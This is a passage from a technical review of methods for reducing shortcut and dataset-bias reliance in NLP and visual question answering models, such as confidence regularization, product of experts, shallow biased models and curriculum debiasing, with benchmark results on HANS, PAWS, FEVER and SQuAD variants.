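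Later methods have not removed the trade-off on QQP. *DBR*'s comparison table, which takes several baselines from earlier work, lists example weighting at 57.4% on PAWS and 85.2% on QQP, and confidence regularization at 43.0% and 89.0%. *DBR*'s own method masks the words that most influence a prediction, more often on examples where a biased model is confident, and penalizes the main model if its prediction changes. It scores 41.8% on PAWS and 90.7% on QQP, against 33.5% and 91.0% for ordinary BERT. *DBR* does better on MNLI, matching ordinary BERT's 84.5% while scoring 68.6% on HANS.

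The source of the softened labels also matters. *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2023) uses a teacher only to measure how much each example depends on shortcuts. It encodes that measure by adding a dummy class to the original label, which takes probability away from the real classes. *DBR*'s table lists this method at 68.1% on HANS and 81.2% on MNLI, with the MNLI score more than three points below ordinary training. The comparison is across papers, but it suggests that softening a label does not by itself protect in-distribution accuracy. Confidence regularization may work partly because it uses the teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes.

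### Which biased examples deserve softening

Amirkhani and Pilehvar found that an ordinary BERT often relies on different words from the biased model, which is another reason to keep biased examples. Many examples are at stake, since both models were right on 55% to 67% of the validation data, depending on the dataset and the biased model. Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that an example is not biased in itself, and that what matters is how the main model treats it.

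Their results also vary by label. In FEVER, BERT often uses clues that the biased model does not when the evidence supports the claim, but mostly relies on the same clues as the biased model when the evidence refutes it. They found the same pattern in MNLI with a hypothesis-only biased model, and suggest that debiasing methods should weaken supported or entailed examples less than the others.

A milder form of this criticism applies to confidence regularization. The method keeps the teacher's ranking of the classes, but $\beta$ depends only on the biased model. If the teacher solved an example by comparing the two sentences properly and the biased model solved it from the word "never", the method softens the label just as much as if both had used "never".

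#### Introspective Distillation

Niu and Zhang (2021), in *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering*, decide how to treat each example by comparing two predictions from one debiased model. They start from a visual question answering model with a separate branch for the shortcut, such as RUBi or learned-mixin with the entropy penalty. One prediction includes the shortcut and the other excludes it. Let $L_s$ be the cross-entropy of the prediction with the shortcut and $L_d$ that of the debiased prediction $d$. The student's target is a mixture of the correct label $y$ and the debiased prediction:

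$$w\,y + (1-w)\,d, \qquad w = \frac{L_s}{L_s + L_d}$$

Suppose the model assigns the correct answer a probability of 95% with the shortcut and 50% without it. The losses are 0.05 and 0.69, so $w$ is 0.07 and the student learns almost entirely from the debiased prediction. Niu and Zhang's example is a question about whether an oven is electric, which can't be determined from the picture. The shortcut model assigns "yes" a high probability because most training questions that begin with "is" have that answer.

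In the opposite case, the correct answer gets 20% with the shortcut and 60% without it. Then $w$ is 0.76 and the student learns mostly from the label. This protects the student from a debiased model that avoids common answers even when they are right. In one example picture, men wear blue and white shirts, so both colors are correct, but the debiased model lowers the score for "white" because it is the usual answer to questions about color.

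The table gives accuracy on VQA-CP v2, then on ordinary VQA v2. CSS is a version of learned-mixin that adds artificial counterexamples to the training data, and CF-VQA is a later method with a question-only branch. With ordinary training, the network used in the first two rows scores 39.79 / 63.42, and the one used in the last two scores 37.09 / 63.12.

| Debiased model | On its own | After Introspective Distillation |
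|---|---|---|
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 52.01 / 56.35 | 51.31 / 62.05 |
| CSS | 58.95 / 56.98 | 60.17 / 62.57 |
| RUBi | 47.60 / 61.16 | 48.54 / 61.86 |
| CF-VQA | 55.05 / 60.94 | 55.17 / 63.40 |

With distillation, learned-mixin and CSS recovered most of the accuracy they had lost on ordinary questions and lost almost none on VQA-CP. For learned-mixin, most of the recovery came from yes/no questions, where the penalty had lowered accuracy the most. Distillation raised its yes/no accuracy on VQA v2 from 65.06% to 77.65%, close to the 81.19% of ordinary training. Since the two columns of scores come from models with different training data, Niu and Zhang also tested on questions held out from VQA-CP's own training set, where learned-mixin improved from 58.38% to 63.68%.

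The direction of the weights was essential. Giving more weight to whichever source fit the training example better lowered the accuracy of learned-mixin's student to 43.04% on VQA-CP, because the shortcut usually fits training data best. Equal weights gave 45.69%. When the two predictions were instead averaged at test time, with no student, every fixed mixture had a lower harmonic mean of the two accuracies than the debiased prediction alone, because a fixed weight stays the same whether the shortcut helps or misleads on a question.

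A student trained on the debiased prediction alone did fairly well, scoring 52.88% on VQA-CP and 59.09% on VQA v2. Adding the labels therefore raises the score by about three points on ordinary questions (VQA v2) and lowers it by about one and a half on the challenge set (VQA-CP).

Niu and Zhang also applied the method to finding answers in a passage, using a variant that picks either the label or the debiased prediction for each example instead of mixing them. They trained BERT only on SQuAD questions whose answers are in the first sentence, and it found 10.95% of answers located elsewhere. Learned-mixin raised this to 71.31%, and distillation to 72.14%. For answers in the first sentence, BERT scored 77.87%, learned-mixin 77.18% and distillation 79.21%.

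Niu and Zhang acknowledge that the method cannot make up for a poor debiased model. On VQA-CP, the student trained with RUBi still scores more than six points below the one trained with CF-VQA.

### Several biases in question answering

Question answering datasets usually contain more than one shortcut. In *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*, Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020) trained four biased models to find an answer in a passage. The first gets only the question word, such as "when" or "where". The second gets the passage without the question, and the third gets only the sentence most similar to the question. The fourth is a small network that gets the full input but can learn only simple patterns. Wu and colleagues trained each model on one half of the biased data and used it to score the other half, so that it wouldn't score examples it had memorized.

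Combining them requires some care, because softening the label of every example that contains any shortcut would affect most of the data. At least one biased model solves 64.8% of the examples in Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries. Wu and colleagues therefore reduce each bias weight when the bias is common. For biased model $k$, they multiply $\beta_k$ by

$$F_k = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of biased model } k}{\text{accuracy of the teacher}}$$

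If a biased model gets 30% of a dataset right and the teacher gets 60%, $F_k$ is 0.5. Multiplying by $F_k$ reduces a bias weight of 0.8 to 0.4, which lowers the temperature from 5 to 1.7. The method also sets $\beta_k$ to zero when the biased model's answer is wrong, and uses the smallest of the four models' products as the final bias weight. The teacher's label is therefore softened only when all four biased models are right, which happens on 23.2% of Natural Questions and 3.4% of SQuAD.

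The table shows how much confidence regularization changed the share of exactly correct answers from BERT trained on Natural Questions. The out-of-distribution column averages results on six other question answering datasets. With ordinary training, BERT scored 63.66% in-distribution and 33.99% out-of-distribution.

| Biased model | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Question word only | −2.59 | +1.56 |
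| Passage without question | −0.95 | +1.97 |
| Most similar sentence | −5.34 | +0.29 |
| Small network | −2.82 | +1.50 |
| All four combined | +1.29 | +2.36 |

With a single biased model, confidence regularization did not preserve in-distribution accuracy. Accuracy fell most with the biased model that solves the most examples (51.0%) and least with the one that solves the fewest (38.5%). This matches the explanation for QQP that the method needs the shortcut to fail on enough training examples.

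The combined version avoids the loss, probably in large part because it leaves most labels unchanged. Other evidence suggests that distillation accounts for much of the benefit. Wu and colleagues also weighted each example's distillation loss by one minus its combined bias weight, which gained 1.72 points out of distribution. Replacing the teacher's probabilities with ordinary labels lowered accuracy by 1.95 points, more than the whole gain. Debiased focal loss with the same four biased models and ordinary labels gained only 0.36 points.

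They also identified two situations in which debiasing hardly helps. On NewsQA, where all four shortcuts work for only 1% of the training examples, no change exceeded half a point. Avoiding shortcuts also gains little if the test set has the same ones as the training set. On RelationExtraction, one of the six test sets, the similar-sentence model alone finds 57.56% of the answers, and confidence regularization with all four biases raised accuracy only from 63.74% to 64.01%.

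*Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) independently tested single-bias confidence regularization by training BERT on SQuAD against six biases in turn, such as the tendency of answers to be short or close to words from the question. On three other datasets, F1 rose by 2.33 points on average, while learned-mixin lowered it by 5.31. Most of the gain came from Natural Questions, where F1 rose by an average of 5.9 points. F1 did not improve on AdversarialQA, whose questions people wrote to fool a model. Some gains did not come from relying less on the shortcut. For example, training against the closeness of answers to question words raised F1 on Natural Questions by 7.5 points, but the model relied on that pattern slightly more.

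Mikula and colleagues also found the method harder to use than it first appears. In their question answering experiments, they had to rescale the biased model's scores to make them useful, and the best scale differed between biases. The scale is a hyperparameter, and Utama and colleagues present the absence of hyperparameters as an advantage of the method because challenge sets rarely come with data for tuning. Training also took about four times as long to converge as ordinary fine-tuning.

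#### A recent use with a small model

*Enhancing the QA Model through a Multi-domain Debiasing Framework* (Wang and Lee, 2026) applies the method to ELECTRA-small, a compact language model from 2020, using the bias weights that Wu and colleagues had computed. The paper tests the model on SQuAD and on AddSent and AddOneSent, two versions of SQuAD with misleading sentences added to the passages. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers. The models in the last two rows also use training data and teachers from other question answering datasets.

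| Training | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.1% | 52.8% | 62.5% |
| Confidence regularization, SQuAD only | 79.0% | 53.5% | 63.1% |
| With HotpotQA | 78.9% | 55.0% | 64.1% |
| With HotpotQA and three more datasets | 79.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |

The debiased models did no worse on ordinary questions, but their gains on the misleading passages were small, and adding HotpotQA raised AddSent accuracy by about twice as much as debiasing had. Wang and Lee compared these models only with ordinarily trained ones, so even the first gain, which was less than a point, could come from distillation alone.

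They also looked at 100 errors that the original model made on the misleading passages. In 61 of them, the model had matched words between the question and the wrong sentence. For example, it answered "Chicago" to a question about Super Bowl 50 because an added sentence said that "Champ Bowl 40" took place there. Their debiasing strategies corrected four of these 61 errors, three of the 25 errors that involved numbers, and none of the 14 that involved confused names.

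## Biases that nobody has identified in advance

Nearly all the biased models in the preceding experiments began with a researcher's description of a shortcut, such as heavy word overlap or an answer that depends only on the type of question. Victor Sanh and three colleagues point out in *Learning from others' mistakes* that producing such a description takes a lot of work, because somebody has to study the dataset closely and may need private details about how the annotators worked. A dataset can also contain shortcuts that the description misses. In experiments by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, for example, debiasing BERT against the hypothesis-only bias in MNLI did not improve its score on HANS.

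In 2020 several groups began to build biased models without first specifying the bias. Most kept the existing training objectives, such as example weighting or the product of experts, and changed only how they obtained the biased model.

### Why training data cannot identify the bias

He et al. argue that a model cannot perform well on a shifted test distribution without additional information. They define a bias as a difference between two distributions, and the training set comes from only one of them.

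Suppose that in some natural language inference dataset, the word "not" appears in a hypothesis exactly when the hypothesis contradicts its premise. A classifier that compares the meanings of the premise and hypothesis and a classifier that looks for "not" both get every training example right. The first will work on new data if the task is inference, and the second will if the task is to detect negation. The training set is the same for both tasks, so no training method can determine from the data alone which classifier to prefer. The problem remains when the correlation is weaker, because the data then show how reliable each clue is in this dataset but not which clue will stay reliable elsewhere.

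A method that succeeds must therefore use some other knowledge. Three kinds are common in this research:

- *Which features are biased.* A researcher decides, for instance, that the hypothesis alone should not determine the label. He and colleagues warn that the chosen features may still miss part of the bias, since the full bias depends on test data that nobody has seen.
- *That the bias is easier to learn than the task.* This requires no description of the bias, but it is an assumption about every bias that matters.
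- *Which examples or groups expose the bias.* Examples from a challenge set do this, and so do labels that mark which pictures show a waterbird on land. Even a small number of them can show which of several trained models is the most robust.

The methods below assume that biases are easy to learn, instead of relying on knowledge of the biased features. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) state this assumption most explicitly, in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*. They argue that understanding language or images should take some minimum complexity, so patterns much simpler than that are unlikely to generalize. They acknowledge that not every bias is guaranteed to be this simple, but they expect complex biases to do less harm because models are less prone to learn them.

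This does not contradict He and colleagues, since the assumption is itself additional information. The practical question is how often it is true.

### A small model trained on all the data

Sanh and colleagues limit the biased model's size. They use TinyBERT, a pretrained model with two layers and about 4 million parameters, while the main model, BERT-base, has 110 million. TinyBERT receives the full input and trains on the same examples as the main model, with ordinary cross-entropy. They then freeze TinyBERT and train the main model with the product of experts. In a second version, they add the main model's ordinary cross-entropy to the loss, with a weight of 0.3, to protect in-distribution accuracy.

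To find out what the small model had learned, the researchers read 1,000 MNLI training examples that it misclassified with high confidence. It predicted contradiction for 46% of them and entailment for 51%. Examples with a negation in the hypothesis made up 43% of the sample and accounted for nearly all the false contradictions. Another 43% were false entailments in which the premise and hypothesis shared at least five words. In one example, the premise describes Jon standing in silence, and the small model labeled the hypothesis "Jon didn't say anything" a contradiction.

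TinyBERT learned both of the best-known biases in MNLI without anyone specifying them. It also tended to predict contradiction when the hypothesis contained negative words such as "dull" or "boring", a pattern that Sanh and colleagues had not been looking for. In a separate test, they added a clue to the label in 20,000 examples. When the clue was right 90% of the time in training, TinyBERT's accuracy on data with a random clue fell to 0%.

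The table gives their MNLI results, averaged over six runs.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | MNLI hard split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT (biased model) | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% | 46.7% |
| BERT, ordinary training | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% | 77.0% |
| BERT, product | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% | 76.5% |
| BERT, product plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% | 77.6% |

The product of experts raises overall HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 68.8%, about as much as Clark and colleagues achieved in 2019 with a biased model designed around word overlap. Runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of about six points on the non-entailment items. Accuracy on the hard split hardly changed, although TinyBERT clearly relies on negation. In the experiments that introduced confidence regularization, using a hypothesis-only model raised accuracy on that split by three points. TinyBERT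 therefore seems to be a good substitute for a model designed around word overlap, but a poor one for a hypothesis-only model.

The results are also weaker on fact verification. The product lowered accuracy on ordinary FEVER data from 85.6% to 82.0% and raised it on FEVER-Symmetric from 55.1% to 60.0%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had gained almost ten points there with a claim-only model, so knowing the bias still helped considerably in this case.

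### A large model trained on very little data

In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) limit the biased model's training data instead of its size. This model, which they call a shallow model, has the same architecture as the main model but trains on only a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

The idea came from an experiment in which the researchers planted a shortcut by appending a number to the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI's training examples. In most of these the number indicated the correct label, and in the rest a wrong one. They trained BERT on the whole dataset and tested it repeatedly on two versions of the same examples, one where the number was always right and one where it was always wrong. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on the first version and almost 0% on the second. This pattern appeared even when the number was right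 in only 60% of the marked training examples, though less sharply than at 90%.

An early checkpoint of the main model could serve as the biased model, but its predictions are too uncertain. Most had a confidence of around 0.4, barely above the 0.33 of a uniform guess among three classes, so the product and weighting methods would change training very little. Utama and colleagues solved this by training the biased model on fewer examples for more epochs, which makes it overfit and become confident.

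Two rules determine how many examples and epochs to use when training the shallow model, and neither requires a challenge set. The model should get 60% to 70% of the unseen training examples right, and more than 90% of its predictions should have a confidence above 0.9. This meant 2,000 examples and three epochs for MNLI, and 500 examples and four epochs for QQP. The shallow model then scores the rest of the training set, which it could not have memorized.

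The next table compares this shallow model with biased models designed for a known bias. The figures for HANS and FEVER-Symmetric are accuracy, and the last column is the F1 score for PAWS pairs with different meanings.

| Training | Biased model | HANS | FEVER-Symmetric | PAWS, non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 61.5 | 63.1 | 17.6 |
| Weighting | Known bias | 69.2 | 66.5 | 51.2 |
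| Weighting | Shallow | 68.6 | 65.6 | 69.9 |
| Product | Known bias | 67.9 | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| Product | Shallow | 68.5 | 65.3 | 69.4 |
| Confidence regularization | Known bias | 69.1 | 66.2 | 30.9 |
| Confidence regularization | Shallow | 67.7 | 66.1 | 33.1 |

On HANS and FEVER-Symmetric, using the shallow model works about as well as using a model of the known bias. This is the best evidence that the bias need not be described in advance, although most of the known-bias figures come from other papers with slightly different training. The large gains on PAWS came with worse performance on ordinary QQP data. There, the product of experts had an F1 score for duplicates of 77.4 with the shallow model and 84.3 with the known-bias model, compared with 87.9 for ordinary training. On MNLI, the product of experts scored 80.7% with the shallow model, 2.2 points below the known-bias version. Utama and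 colleagues think the shallow model captures several biases at once and therefore reduces the influence of more training examples.

They try to recover some of this accuracy by annealing, which weakens the biased model during training. At step $t$ they replace its probabilities $b_k$ with

$$\frac{b_k^{\,\alpha_t}}{\sum_j b_j^{\,\alpha_t}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 - \frac{t}{T}(1-a)$$

where $T$ is the total number of steps. They use $a = 0.8$, so a biased prediction of 80%, 10% and 10% ends up at about 73%, 14% and 14%. With the product this raised MNLI accuracy from 80.7% to 81.9% and lowered the HANS score from 68.5% to 66.8%. In tests on QQP, lowering $a$ to 0.6 still gave a reasonable balance. With $a = 0$, where the biased model has no influence by the end, the score on PAWS fell back to that of ordinary training. A main model can evidently pick up a shortcut late in training even after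 it has learned to do without it.

A sample of 2,000 examples might easily miss a bias, so Utama and colleagues trained ten shallow models on different samples of MNLI. One learned nothing and scored 33%, a failure that is easy to notice. The other nine scored between 61% and 65%, and all did much better on examples that a word-overlap model or a hypothesis-only model could solve, but such examples tend to be easier for any model. The nine also correctly classified 56% to 59% of the examples that the word-overlap model got wrong, so they had learned something besides word overlap, which could be another bias or real inference.

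### A small and a large model trained together

Clark and colleagues first tried reusing their two-stage method, replacing the hand-designed biased model with a smaller network. This version always did badly, sometimes close to random guessing. The smaller networks had up to half as many parameters as the main model and did well on their own, so they had learned much more than the bias. Multiplying the two models' predictions during training then made the main model less likely to use valid evidence.

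Mixed Capacity Ensembling trains a smaller and a larger model at the same time. The loss is the cross-entropy of the product of the two models' predictions plus 0.2 times the cross-entropy of the smaller model alone. Either model could learn a simple pattern, but both parts of the loss fall when the smaller model learns it. The larger model learns complex patterns because the smaller one cannot represent them well. After training, only the larger model makes predictions.

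The larger model may still learn part of the shortcut. Clark and colleagues prevent this by making the two models conditionally independent given the label, which is the assumption behind the product of experts. For every batch, the method fits a small classifier on each model's features to predict the label as well as possible from those features alone. It then multiplies the two classifiers' predicted probabilities and divides by the class frequencies. If both models use the same clue, the product counts it twice. For example, suppose there are two equally common classes and the word "not" indicates contradiction with 80% probability. If both models use the word, each predicts contradiction with 80% probability and the combined prediction is 94%, which is too high. Training can lower the loss by making one model stop using the word.

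The method improved results on every dataset that Clark and colleagues tried, including those with planted biases, both MNLI biases, and misleading picture backgrounds. The largest reported gain was ten points, on visual question answering. In some cases the method nearly matched a product of experts that used a biased model built for the known bias. But when both models were the same size, it often did worse than ordinary training, because the model meant to capture the bias also learned complex patterns.

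In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) build the biased model on the main model's shallow representations, rather than as a separate network, and train the two together. They report high in-distribution accuracy and competitive results on the challenge sets of three language tasks, ahead of other debiasing methods on two of them.

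### Early mistakes

One influential method, *Learning from Failure* (Nam et al., 2020), uses the order in which a network learns. It trains two networks side by side. The biased network's loss gives extra weight to examples that network already classifies correctly, which reinforces whatever it learned first. The main network gives more weight to examples on which the biased network's loss is high relative to its own.

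*Just Train Twice*, by Liu and colleagues (2021), is simpler. It trains an ordinary model for a few epochs and collects the training examples it still gets wrong. It then trains a second model from scratch, counting each of these examples several times. Training requires no group labels or description of the bias. However, Liu and colleagues do use group labels on a small validation set to choose the number of epochs and the extra weight, and these labels mark which examples contradict the shortcut.

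*Curriculum Debiasing* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides later evidence that networks learn some known biases first. The paper studies adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted into a frozen language model, and LoRA, which trains small additions to the model's weight matrices. In the main tests, both methods change less than 1% of BERT's parameters. The models quickly learned MNLI examples that fit the word-overlap shortcut, however few parameters they could change, but they learned examples that contradict the shortcut more slowly as the number of trainable parameters fell.

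BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI and 62.5% on HANS with full training, 82.6% and 52.5% with an adapter, and 83.6% and 51.0% with LoRA. Using an adapter or LoRA therefore sacrificed little in-distribution accuracy but nearly all of BERT's robustness.

### How strong the biased model should be

The biased model has to be strong enough to capture the bias but too weak to learn the task. Sanh and colleagues tested this by replacing TinyBERT with larger models of up to 41.4 million parameters. HANS scores rose at first and MNLI accuracy fell slightly. With the largest biased model, the main model got 97% of the non-entailment items in HANS right but only 3% of the entailment items. Its accuracy on MNLI was 28%, worse than guessing.

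The collapse happens because the few examples on which the biased model is confidently wrong dominate the product's gradient as that model gets stronger. The main model then learns to predict the opposite of what the biased model predicts.

There may be no single right size for a biased model. In *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained seven kinds of biased model for several known biases and combined each with a BERT-base main model. The table gives the main model's accuracy on examples chosen to contradict each bias. The simple classifier is a small neural network for the two FEVER biases and logistic regression for MNLI.

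| Biased model | FEVER, claim only | FEVER, evidence only | MNLI, all hypothesis words in premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 88.1% | 28.6% |
| Simple classifier | 87.8% | 94.2% | 38.9% |
| BERT-tiny | 86.9% | 96.0% | 45.3% |
| BERT-mini | 86.8% | 95.0% | 43.0% |
| BERT-small | 87.7% | 94.4% | 40.7% |
| BERT-medium | 87.2% | 94.4% | 36.8% |
| BERT-base | 89.8% | 93.9% | 37.8% |

The largest biased model worked best for the claim-only bias, and a very small one worked best for the other two. For word overlap, the widely used logistic regression produced a smaller gain than BERT-tiny, which suggests it was too weak to capture the whole pattern. The differences for the evidence-only bias are too small to rank the models with confidence, since each score is an average of three runs with standard deviations of around one point. The evidence-only models also raised accuracy on ordinary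 FEVER data from 86.1% to at least 92%. Debiasing usually lowers accuracy on ordinary data, so removing a shortcut is probably not the only reason for the FEVER gains.

Zhao and colleagues' method worked with a biased model as large as the main model, while Sanh and colleagues' main model collapsed with a smaller one. The difference is probably due to the training data. Sanh and colleagues trained their biased model on all the examples, but Zhao and colleagues trained each of theirs only on examples that contain the bias in question, which gives a large model less opportunity to learn the rest of the task. Zhao and colleagues also chose the size that scored best on examples that contradict the bias, so both selecting the training examples and choosing the size required knowing the bias.

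### When easy examples are sound

Some simple patterns are correct. In visual question answering, for example, a question that begins "How many" needs a number as its answer, and a model can infer this without the picture. A small biased model will learn this rule, and the larger main model may then fail to learn it. Clark and colleagues therefore keep the small model at test time, but only to rule out answers to which it gives an extremely low probability. The main model chooses among the rest.

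Sanh and colleagues also tested their method on question answering, using SQuAD and AddSent, a version of SQuAD with misleading sentences in the passages. Ordinary BERT had F1 scores of 88.7 on SQuAD and 54.0 on AddSent. The product alone raised the AddSent score to 54.9 but lowered the SQuAD score to 83.1. Adding the ordinary loss raised both scores, to 56.8 on AddSent and 86.5 on SQuAD, whereas on MNLI it had reduced the benefit on HANS's non-entailment items. Sanh and colleagues suggest that the small model had learned useful information about SQuAD, which the main model needed to keep.

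Lee and colleagues go further and use the easy examples on purpose. Their method, Curriculum Debiasing, trains mostly on biased examples at first and shifts gradually to the others. They reason that a model learns real features of the task from biased examples as well as the shortcut, and can build on these later. BERT-tiny gives each training example a bias score $b_y$, its probability for the correct label. At epoch $t$ of $T$ the probability of including the example is

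$$P = \alpha\, b_y^{\,S}, \qquad S = \beta - \frac{2t}{T}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the exponent falls from 1 to −1. An example with a bias score of 0.9 therefore starts with nine times the sampling weight of one with a score of 0.1. Halfway through, the weights are equal, and by the end the ratio has reversed.

The table compares the method with earlier ones, all applied to BERT with an adapter and using the same BERT-tiny biased model. It lists challenge-set accuracy first, then ordinary accuracy.

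| Training | HANS / MNLI | FEVER-Symmetric / FEVER | PAWS / QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.5 / 82.6 | 56.8 / 86.5 | 34.5 / 89.4 |
| Weighting | 60.0 / 77.5 | 61.0 / 78.7 | 50.9 / 81.8 |
| Product | 62.7 / 79.8 | 56.2 / 73.6 | 44.1 / 82.6 |
| Product plus ordinary loss | 54.8 / 80.0 | 56.5 / 78.3 | 39.8 / 86.3 |
| Curriculum Debiasing | 64.1 / 84.1 | 63.8 / 87.2 | 39.7 / 90.5 |

Curriculum Debiasing is the only method here that improves all six scores. It has the best results on HANS and FEVER-Symmetric. Simple weighting leads on PAWS by eleven points but loses almost eight points on QQP. Much of the gain recovers what the adapter had lost, since fully trained BERT scores 62.5% on HANS and 63.2% on FEVER-Symmetric without any debiasing.

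The order of the examples alone makes a difference. Lee and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B, a 2024 language model with a billion parameters, trained with LoRA. Starting with biased examples raised its HANS accuracy from 61.3% to 65.1%, while starting with unbiased ones lowered it to 59.8%, so the approach still has some effect on a newer and larger model. But Llama scored 67.8% with ordinary full training, so the improvement doesn't establish that the curriculum is the best way to make that model robust.

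Utama and colleagues' annealing does the opposite, giving biased examples more influence toward the end of training. Too much annealing reduced robustness. It seems safer for a model to learn from biased examples early, when later training can still correct the shortcut.

### Several biases at once

A biased model found automatically can capture several shortcuts, which helps if a researcher would have named only one. Utama and colleagues checked this by training BERT on MNLI with confidence regularization and testing it on four other NLI datasets. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with ordinary training.

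| Test data | Biased model for word overlap | Shallow biased model |
|---|---|---|
| SICK | +1.2 | +3.0 |
| RTE | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| GLUE diagnostic set | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| SciTail | +1.4 | +0.4 |

The shallow model never made the results worse, and its average gain was 1.1 points, versus 0.4 for the word-overlap model. Most of the shallow model's average gain comes from SICK, and its other gains are half a point or less. The evidence favors the shallow model but doesn't show a large benefit.

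Correcting for one bias can also interfere with correcting for another. Zhao and colleagues found that adding a biased model for negation to the product sometimes lowered the score on HANS, which contains no examples of the negation bias. They could notice this and drop the extra model because they had built a separate one for each bias. A single small or shallow model mixes the biases together, so researchers can't remove just one.

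### When the training set has no exceptions

Every method in this section looks for the examples that a biased model gets wrong. In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) tested what happens when the training set has hardly any such examples. They clustered the examples in MNLI and QQP by a trained model's representations of them, and counted an example as an exception if its label differed from the most common label in its cluster. They removed the exceptions from the training set, which left about 80% of the data, and kept only exceptions in the test set.

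Reif and Schwartz used RoBERTa-large, which is bigger and stronger than BERT-base. When they trained it on the reduced training sets, its accuracy on the exceptions fell from 71.9% to 50.5% for MNLI and from 73.5% to 31.3% for QQP. On HANS, accuracy on non-entailment items fell from 56.5% to 2.9%. They then applied Utama and colleagues' shallow model with example weighting to the same reduced sets. This raised accuracy on the exceptions to only 50.7% for MNLI and 33.1% for QQP, gains of 0.2 and 1.8 points with standard deviations of about one point. Another method, which trains only on examples for which the model's predictions keep changing, did no better.

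This is close to the impossibility that He and colleagues describe, and it matches their planted-clue test, where every method failed once the clue was always right. Reif and Schwartz's experiment is deliberately extreme, because most real datasets contain some exceptions. When they put back 20% of the exceptions they had removed, which for MNLI is roughly 4% of the original training set, the model recovered about half of its lost accuracy. Restoring more helped much less, and accuracy was still below its original level with 70% of the exceptions restored.

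A confident mistake by the biased model can mean that the shortcut failed or that an annotator chose the wrong label. The biased model's output doesn't distinguish these cases, and methods that depend on exceptions to the shortcut emphasize both in the same way.

### Choosing the settings without a challenge set

A method that needs no description of the bias may still depend on a challenge set for tuning. Clark and colleagues chose the weight on the smaller model's loss using development data from the same source as their challenge sets. They recognized the problem and limited it by using one value, 0.2, for every dataset. A value that works for such different tasks will probably be reasonable for a new one, but they still chose it using examples that expose the biases.

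Utama and colleagues used no challenge sets to tune the shallow model. They took their target of 60% to 70% accuracy from their experiment with a planted shortcut. This target worked for MNLI, FEVER and QQP, but a dataset with weaker biases might need a less accurate shallow model, and researchers could not tell this from its training data.

Lee and colleagues varied both settings of Curriculum Debiasing and measured the effect on BERT with an adapter. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.4, raising $\beta$ from 1.0 to 1.4 changed MNLI accuracy only from 83.7% to 83.9%, but HANS accuracy fell from 65.8% to 50.1%. Someone choosing between these two values using ordinary test data would therefore slightly prefer 1.4, which removes all the method's benefit. MNLI accuracy was highest with $\beta$ between 0.6 and 0.8, where HANS accuracy was also good, at over 64%. Lee and colleagues consider their method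 less sensitive to its settings than earlier ones. The size of the biased model also makes fairly little difference. With LoRA, replacing BERT-tiny with the larger BERT-small raised the HANS score from 58.2% to 60.6% and lowered the PAWS score from 41.5% to 39.1%.

Other methods from 2025 also work without anyone naming the bias first. *EDGE* (2025) requires no predefined bias types or labels. It works for text and images, with either full training or methods that need less compute, such as adapters. *CURE* (2025), which is for pretrained language models, takes about a tenth of the training time of debiasing methods that use a large language model. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, RoBERTa trained with *CURE* was about five points more accurate than one of those methods.

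*CURE* also lets its user control how strongly the classifier relies on shortcuts. More reliance raises accuracy if new data will resemble the training data, and less helps if they won't. The user no longer has to know what the shortcuts are, but still has to judge how reliable they will be in the data the classifier is used on.

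## Whether the trained model has stopped relying on the bias

Researchers mostly judge debiasing by accuracy on a challenge set, but a higher score can have several causes. The main model may have learned to do the task without the shortcut. It may also have learned to avoid the answer the shortcut predicts, which works on a challenge set where the shortcut is usually wrong. It may have switched to another shortcut that still works on the challenge set, or the researchers may have chosen the settings that did best on that set.

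The earlier HANS results probably arose partly because the model answered against the shortcut. Example weighting raised accuracy on non-entailment items with shared words but lowered it by the same amount on the matching entailment items, so the non-entailment results alone would show a large improvement.

### Probing the internal representation

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested whether debiasing removes the bias from inside the model. BERT converts each sentence pair into a vector, and a final layer computes the logits from that vector. They removed this layer from trained models and trained a new linear classifier, called a probe, to detect a biased feature from the vector alone. One probe detects whether the hypothesis contains any of 27 negative words, such as "not" or "never". Another detects whether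 every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, and a third whether the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. Half of each probe's examples have the feature, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Accuracy is a poor measure of what the vector contains, because a probe can memorize examples. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured how efficiently the probe learns. Suppose a sender has to transmit the probe's labels to a receiver who already has the vectors. Without a probe, each yes-or-no label costs one bit. If a probe trained on the labels sent so far gives the next label a probability of $q$, that label costs $-\log_2 q$ bits, or 0.15 bits when $q$ is 90%. The sender retrains the probe as more labels arrive, starting after the first 2%. The compression score compares the two costs for $N$ labels:

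$$C = \frac{N}{\text{total bits with the probe}}$$

A score of 1 means that the vectors don't help, and a higher score means that the feature is easier to extract.

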